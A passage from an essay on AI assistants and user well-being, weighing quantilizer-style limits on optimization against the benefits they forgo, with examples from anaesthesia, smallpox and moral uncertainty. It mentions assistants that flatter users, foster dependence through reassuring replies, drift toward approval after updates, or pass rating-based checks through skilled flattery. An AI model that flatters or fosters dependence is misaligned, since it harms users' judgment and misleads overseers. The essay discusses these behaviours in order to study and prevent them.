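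These measures would also help with harms that build up over time, like those of the twenty reassuring evenings. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous romantic signals and gets weeks of comforting replies, which delay an honest look at the situation. They therefore want developers to judge whole conversations by how they turn out, and assistants to watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions.

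They also propose that developers rerun the same scenarios after each major update to see whether the assistant has become more approving or more withholding, a change they call "update drift". This test might have caught the GPT-4o problem before release. Unlike a KL divergence, it measures change in a direction that matters, but it can detect only the kinds of change that someone thought to include.

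Critics may object that long-term follow-up is noisy and invades privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and want providers to collect as little data as possible, only from people who opt in. This protects privacy but could bias the results, because people who have become isolated or dependent may be less likely to answer.

Follow-up and repeated scenarios would test mild optimization only if developers also measured how far each version had moved from the reference model. To test it directly, researchers could train several versions of one assistant on the same ratings, with KL divergences of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 nats from the same reference model. They could then randomly assign users to these versions or to the reference model. After six months, they could compare users' moods, progress on wishes stated at the start, and contact with friends. If all three improved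 at 0.1 nats but contact with friends suffered at 2, that would directly support the proposal. If contact with friends already suffered at 0.1 nats, a small distance would not be enough to keep the assistant where theories of well-being agree.

Rare harms would still be hard to detect. If an assistant led one user in 1,000 into something like the dependent life, a trial would need about 3,000 people per version to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each dose.

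## The benefit forgone by staying close to ordinary lives

A trial of mild versions can show how each one affects its users, but not what those users would have gained from an assistant that searched harder. How much they miss depends on how common very good outcomes are, how well their lives are already going, and which theory of well-being is true.

### What a weaker search gives up

Suppose that U and D are jointly normal across B, with a correlation of 0.6. An assistant that picks at random from the top 10% of options by U gets an average U of about 1.75 standard deviations, and one that picks from the top 0.1% gets about 3.37. The first assistant therefore gives up about 1.6 standard deviations on U and about 1.0 on D. On desire theory, a course with the first assistant's average D of 1.05 is better than about 85% of ordinary courses, while one with the second's average of 2.02 is better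 than about 98%. If H and O have the same correlation with U, the loss is the same on the other two theories.

Caution gives up more benefit when the proxy is better. The loss on D is about 1.45 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.9, but only about 0.3 at 0.2. Recovering that loss increases the risk, because a quantilizer that samples from the top 0.1% instead of the top 10% can make a hidden harm up to 1,000 times as common as in B, rather than up to 10 times. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful.

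Under a normal distribution, extremely good options are so rare that even a strong search gains only a few standard deviations. With a heavy upper tail, staying close to ordinary lives forgoes much more. Suppose an option's value exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1, and U ranks the options perfectly. The table gives averages in standard deviations above the mean of B.

| Distribution of value | Top 10% | Top 0.1% | Share of the gain that the cautious assistant keeps |
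|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.75 | 3.37 | 52% |
| Power law | 2.0 | 15.6 | 13% |

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), quantilizing is appealing because it makes extreme options improbable. These include the extremely good options, which account for most of the value in the second row.

It is uncertain whether human lives resemble that row. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the best experiences are far better than most others. They cite a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If intensity followed a power law, ratios that large would be this common only if average intensity were infinite. The answers are therefore hard to believe if taken literally, and people probably can't judge such ratios well.

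El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that extreme proxy scores are an excellent guide to true value when true value has a heavy tail and the proxy's errors have a thinner one. This is also the case in which caution would forgo the most benefit, even though it is least needed there. But a designer who sees only the proxy score U can't tell whether its highest values come from very good options or very large errors.

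### Improvements that were never typical

In October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a growth from his neck. Before then, most surgical patients had been awake and in agony. Anaesthesia is good according to hedonism because it prevents pain, according to desire theory because patients badly want to avoid that pain, and according to objective-list theory because it allows operations that restore health and that few patients could have endured without it.

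A limit on distance from ordinary practice would have counted against painless surgery. Suppose one operation in 100,000 was painless before 1846 because the patient happened to faint. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, starting from those operations, could have made at most one in 10,000 painless. Making all of them painless would have meant a KL divergence of log(100,000), or about 11.5 nats. The KL divergence would have been the same for an equally rare new practice that harmed everyone. If no operation in the base distribution B was painless, no quantilizer could have chosen a painless one, and the KL divergence would have been infinite.

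Smallpox eradication was unusual in another way. By 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign, most people never caught the disease, and vaccination was routine. A limit on how unusual each person's life could be would therefore have allowed every vaccination. But a world without smallpox had no precedent in recorded history, so a limit on how unusual the world could become would have counted against the campaign's goal. The last natural case occurred in 1977. The theories also agree that eradication was good, since smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it and left many survivors scarred or blind.

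Both cases belong in the "untypical but agreed" cell of the earlier two-by-two table. They are easier to judge now than they were at the time. A drug that makes someone unconscious while strangers cut him open sounds like something the theories might disagree about, and chloroform, which came into use soon after ether, had killed a patient by early 1848.

Moorhouse and MacAskill, too, trace much of the theories' present agreement to shared causes, such as money, education and health. Their explanation doesn't involve how typical a life is. All three theories can support a new treatment that restores health, even the first time anyone uses it.

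### Who pays most

The same limit denies people more benefit when their present lives are far worse than typical. Suppose well-being across the population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a woman with severe chronic pain is at −3. The advice that people in her position usually get leads to lives that average −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a KL limit of 0.5 nats, an assistant's advice can raise that average by one of these smaller standard deviations, to −2.5, which is still worse than 99% of lives. Reaching the population average would take 18 nats. Someone whose usual advice leads to an average life would give up much less that matters under the 0.5-nat limit.

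A designer could use advice given to the whole population as the base distribution, but much of it would be useless to a user with pain. Exercise advice meant for people without pain might even make her worse.

Staying close to ordinary lives also forgoes a large benefit for someone with one terrible problem in an otherwise good life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that well-being may behave like a product of factors, such as health, relationships and material comfort, so that doing badly on one removes much of the benefit of the others. Suppose a life has five factors between 0 and 1, with four at 0.9 and one at 0.2. Their product is 0.13. An assistant that may raise one factor by at most 0.1 can increase the product to only 0.20, but raising the bad factor to 0.9 would increase it to 0.59. If all five factors are at 0.8 and none can go above 0.9, the limit makes no difference, because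 no single factor could rise by more than 0.1 anyway.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model, which Moorhouse and MacAskill apply mainly to the far future, leaves out negative value. The objection also matters for individuals, because a life of constant agony may be worse than no life at all, and a product of positive numbers can't represent that. The example may therefore understate what the worst-off person loses.

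People in serious trouble have more to gain from an unusual course and often less to lose, which favours looser limits on the advice an assistant gives them. But desperate people are also easier to persuade with false promises, so a designer who loosened the limits would need better checks on the advice.

### How much each theory says is lost

The benefit lost through restraint can look small under one theory of well-being and very large under another. Suppose a person gets 3 units of some good under restraint but could get 30 under strong optimization. If value rises in proportion to the amount, the person gets 10% of the possible value. If value follows 1 − exp(−x), which levels off quickly, the person gets 95%.

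A hedonist may hold that twice as much pleasure is always twice as good, and so regard the forgone bliss as vast. An objective-list theorist may think that a person with several close friends and a fair understanding of the world already has most of what matters, and so loses little. But some hedonists could accept diminishing returns for pleasure, and an objective-list theorist might deny them for knowledge.

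Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give an evolutionary reason to think human pleasure is far below what is possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal affects those chances as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Boredom and tolerance also weaken the pleasures people do have. Shulman and Bostrom think engineered minds could enjoy pleasures as intense as the worst torments.

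They make similar claims for the other theories. A digital mind could have desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist. It could also have more knowledge, deeper friendships and greater achievements than any human. So all three theories may imply that typical human lives fall far short of what is possible. But the paper is mostly about new kinds of minds. They expect radical changes to existing humans to be more expensive and to risk destroying things people value about themselves. An assistant that only advises a human therefore has much less to offer.

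### When the largest stakes decide

A designer who is unsure which theory is true might average the theories' scores, weighted by how likely each theory is, and choose the option with the highest average. Calvin Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) examines this rule for moral theories, where the scores measure choiceworthiness, the strength of the moral reasons for an option. In one of his examples, a moderate theory scores two options 10 and 5, while a fanatical theory scores them 5 and 1,000,000. The rule still requires someone who is 99.999% sure of the moderate theory to choose the second option, as the fanatical theory recommends, because the expected scores are about 10 and 15.

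Baker doesn't discuss theories of well-being, but the same arithmetic applies if the theories share a scale. Suppose an ordinary good course scores 10 on all three theories, and a lifetime in a pleasure machine scores 10,000 on hedonism and −20 on the other two. The machine has the higher expected score whenever hedonism is more than 0.3% likely. At 1%, staying with the ordinary course gives up about 70 points in expectation. Maximizing the expected score could also favour restraint, if some unlikely theory implied that entering the machine was a catastrophe.

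One response is to convert the scores into a utility that can't exceed some limit. Baker tests the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which barely changes small scores but never goes above 100. Another response is to rescale the theories so that their scores all have the same variance across the available options. The table applies each method to the ordinary course, the machine and a present life that scores zero on every theory.

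| Method | Likelihood of hedonism above which the machine wins | The same, if the machine gave 100 times as much pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the raw scores | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| Limiting utility to 100 | 25% | 25% |
| Equalizing variance | 53% | 53% |

Both alternatives stop an unlikely version of hedonism from deciding everything, but Baker objects to each. A limit can hide differences in what is at stake. Suppose one theory has 100,000 points at stake and a 49% chance of being true, and another has 10,000 points and a 51% chance. If utility is limited to 100, the option the second theory ranks highest wins by 51 to 49. A designer should also be unsure whether such a limit is appropriate. If the designer also weighs that doubt by how much is at stake, the fanatical theory may regain its influence.

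Equalizing variance ignores the stakes almost entirely, as the last column shows. Baker imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of aid to the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion about taking it easy. He thinks the person should give much more weight to aid, because much more is at stake if Singer is right. This method gives the two views equal weight.

A designer also cannot settle the matter by looking for the correct scale. Baker points out that any theory has amplified versions, which imply the same verdicts for the same reasons but multiply the stakes. Hardly any evidence could distinguish a theory from its amplified versions. So no estimate of the total benefit forgone is neutral, because the choice of scale can make it enormous or negative.

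Thresholds on every theory avoid averaging, but they let any one theory veto a large benefit on the others, however unlikely that theory is.

### The same question about the long-run future

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much value humanity could lose even if it avoids obvious disasters. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with little suffering and a thriving natural world. In their illustrative figures, this future has 80% of the value of the best feasible one if value has a suitable upper limit, but only 0.01% if value keeps growing with the resources people use. They conclude that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures is close to the best.

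Their argument also limits how far present agreement about well-being can be trusted. An advanced civilization could create beings in constant bliss without friendship or knowledge, or beings with every desire fulfilled but little pleasure. A future full of the blissful beings might lose nearly everything of value if an objective-list theory is correct, while a future rich in friendship and achievement might waste most of its resources if hedonism is correct. Keeping everyone close to present human lives would avoid the choice between these futures, but on many views it would give up most of the value of either.

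The value of caution also depends on how different views are put on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, to a bold one, with a 70% chance of a near-best future but a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option is much better if all views agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best future. It is slightly better if the views have equal variance, and much worse under a third method that compares the views in pairs.

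People need not live badly in a future that loses most of the possible value. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes a warning against thinking of a future as barren because it achieves only a tiny fraction of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill also count excessive caution among possible moral disasters, because a society obsessed with avoiding error could become meddlesome and stifle the freedom it needs to improve.

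Some writers propose dividing the future between the two aims. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests that ordinary human values could govern the region around Earth while AIs that reflect carefully on ethics direct distant resources. This would satisfy both common-sense ethics, which mostly concerns what happens nearby, and a cosmic ethics that seeks the most value overall. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar compromise, in which digital minds that benefit enormously from resources receive 99.99% of them and humans 0.01%. They estimate that total utilitarians would get about 99.99% of what they want and ordinary humans perhaps 90% or more.

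The compromise works because the universe is so large, and one person's life offers much less room for it. If the man gave 0.01% of his week to friendship and the rest to pleasure, he would have about one minute for his friends. An assistant can help him find a balance, but it can't give both a hedonist and an objective-list theorist nearly everything they want for him.

### Waiting, asking and making exceptions

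A defender of restraint can reply that it need only be temporary. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes MacAskill's idea of "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future. Similarly, an assistant could stay close to ordinary advice until people know more.

Suppose a stronger assistant has a 90% chance of adding 1 point a year to someone's life for thirty years, and a 10% chance of irreversibly subtracting 3 points a year over the same period. Starting now has an expected value of 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 90 = 18. If waiting two years would reveal whether the assistant helps or harms, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 28 = 25.2. If those two years reveal nothing, the expected value of waiting and then starting anyway is 16.8.

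Developers who wait therefore need a way to learn about stronger optimization, and using a mild assistant may not provide one. *Embedded Agency* notes that some failures are hard to see at low levels of optimization because they begin only when the system is powerful enough. Developers would have to test stronger versions on a small scale, with volunteers who could stop. They would also need a way to judge unfamiliar results on all three theories, because if they called results bad for being unusual, they would never lift the restraint. Delay also harms people who would have benefited sooner. Before it was eradicated, smallpox killed about two million people in 1967 alone.

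Another reply is that people who want more can ask for it, but they would have to know what is available. Few surgical patients in 1840 would have asked for a drug that nobody had yet used in surgery. People can also adapt to a poor situation, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a future could lose most of its potential without its inhabitants being discontented. Like other forms of deference, relying on requests also favours desire theory, so the assistant would still need evidence that a requested change was good on the other two theories.

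A designer could instead exempt large gains on which the theories agree, but these are hard to recognize without relying on typicality. Anaesthesia suggests some signs. It relieved something that was bad on every theory, it was clear why it helped, and it wore off within hours, so patients could judge it afterwards with a clear head. Smallpox eradication couldn't be undone so easily, but whole countries eliminated the disease before the world did, which gave evidence of what eradication would bring. The dependent life lacks these signs. The man loses his novel and his brother, and the person best placed to report on that life is still dependent on the assistant.

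These signs would miss some real improvements, such as those whose benefits appear only after a permanent change. They would also let some mistakes through. Suppose one unusual option in 1,000 is a large gain on every theory, and a test approves 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the approved options would be such gains. If a small trial then checked the approved options with the same accuracy, and its errors were independent of the test's, about 89% of the options that passed both would be such gains. The errors would not be independent if the test and the trial both relied on users' ratings, because skilled flattery could pass both.
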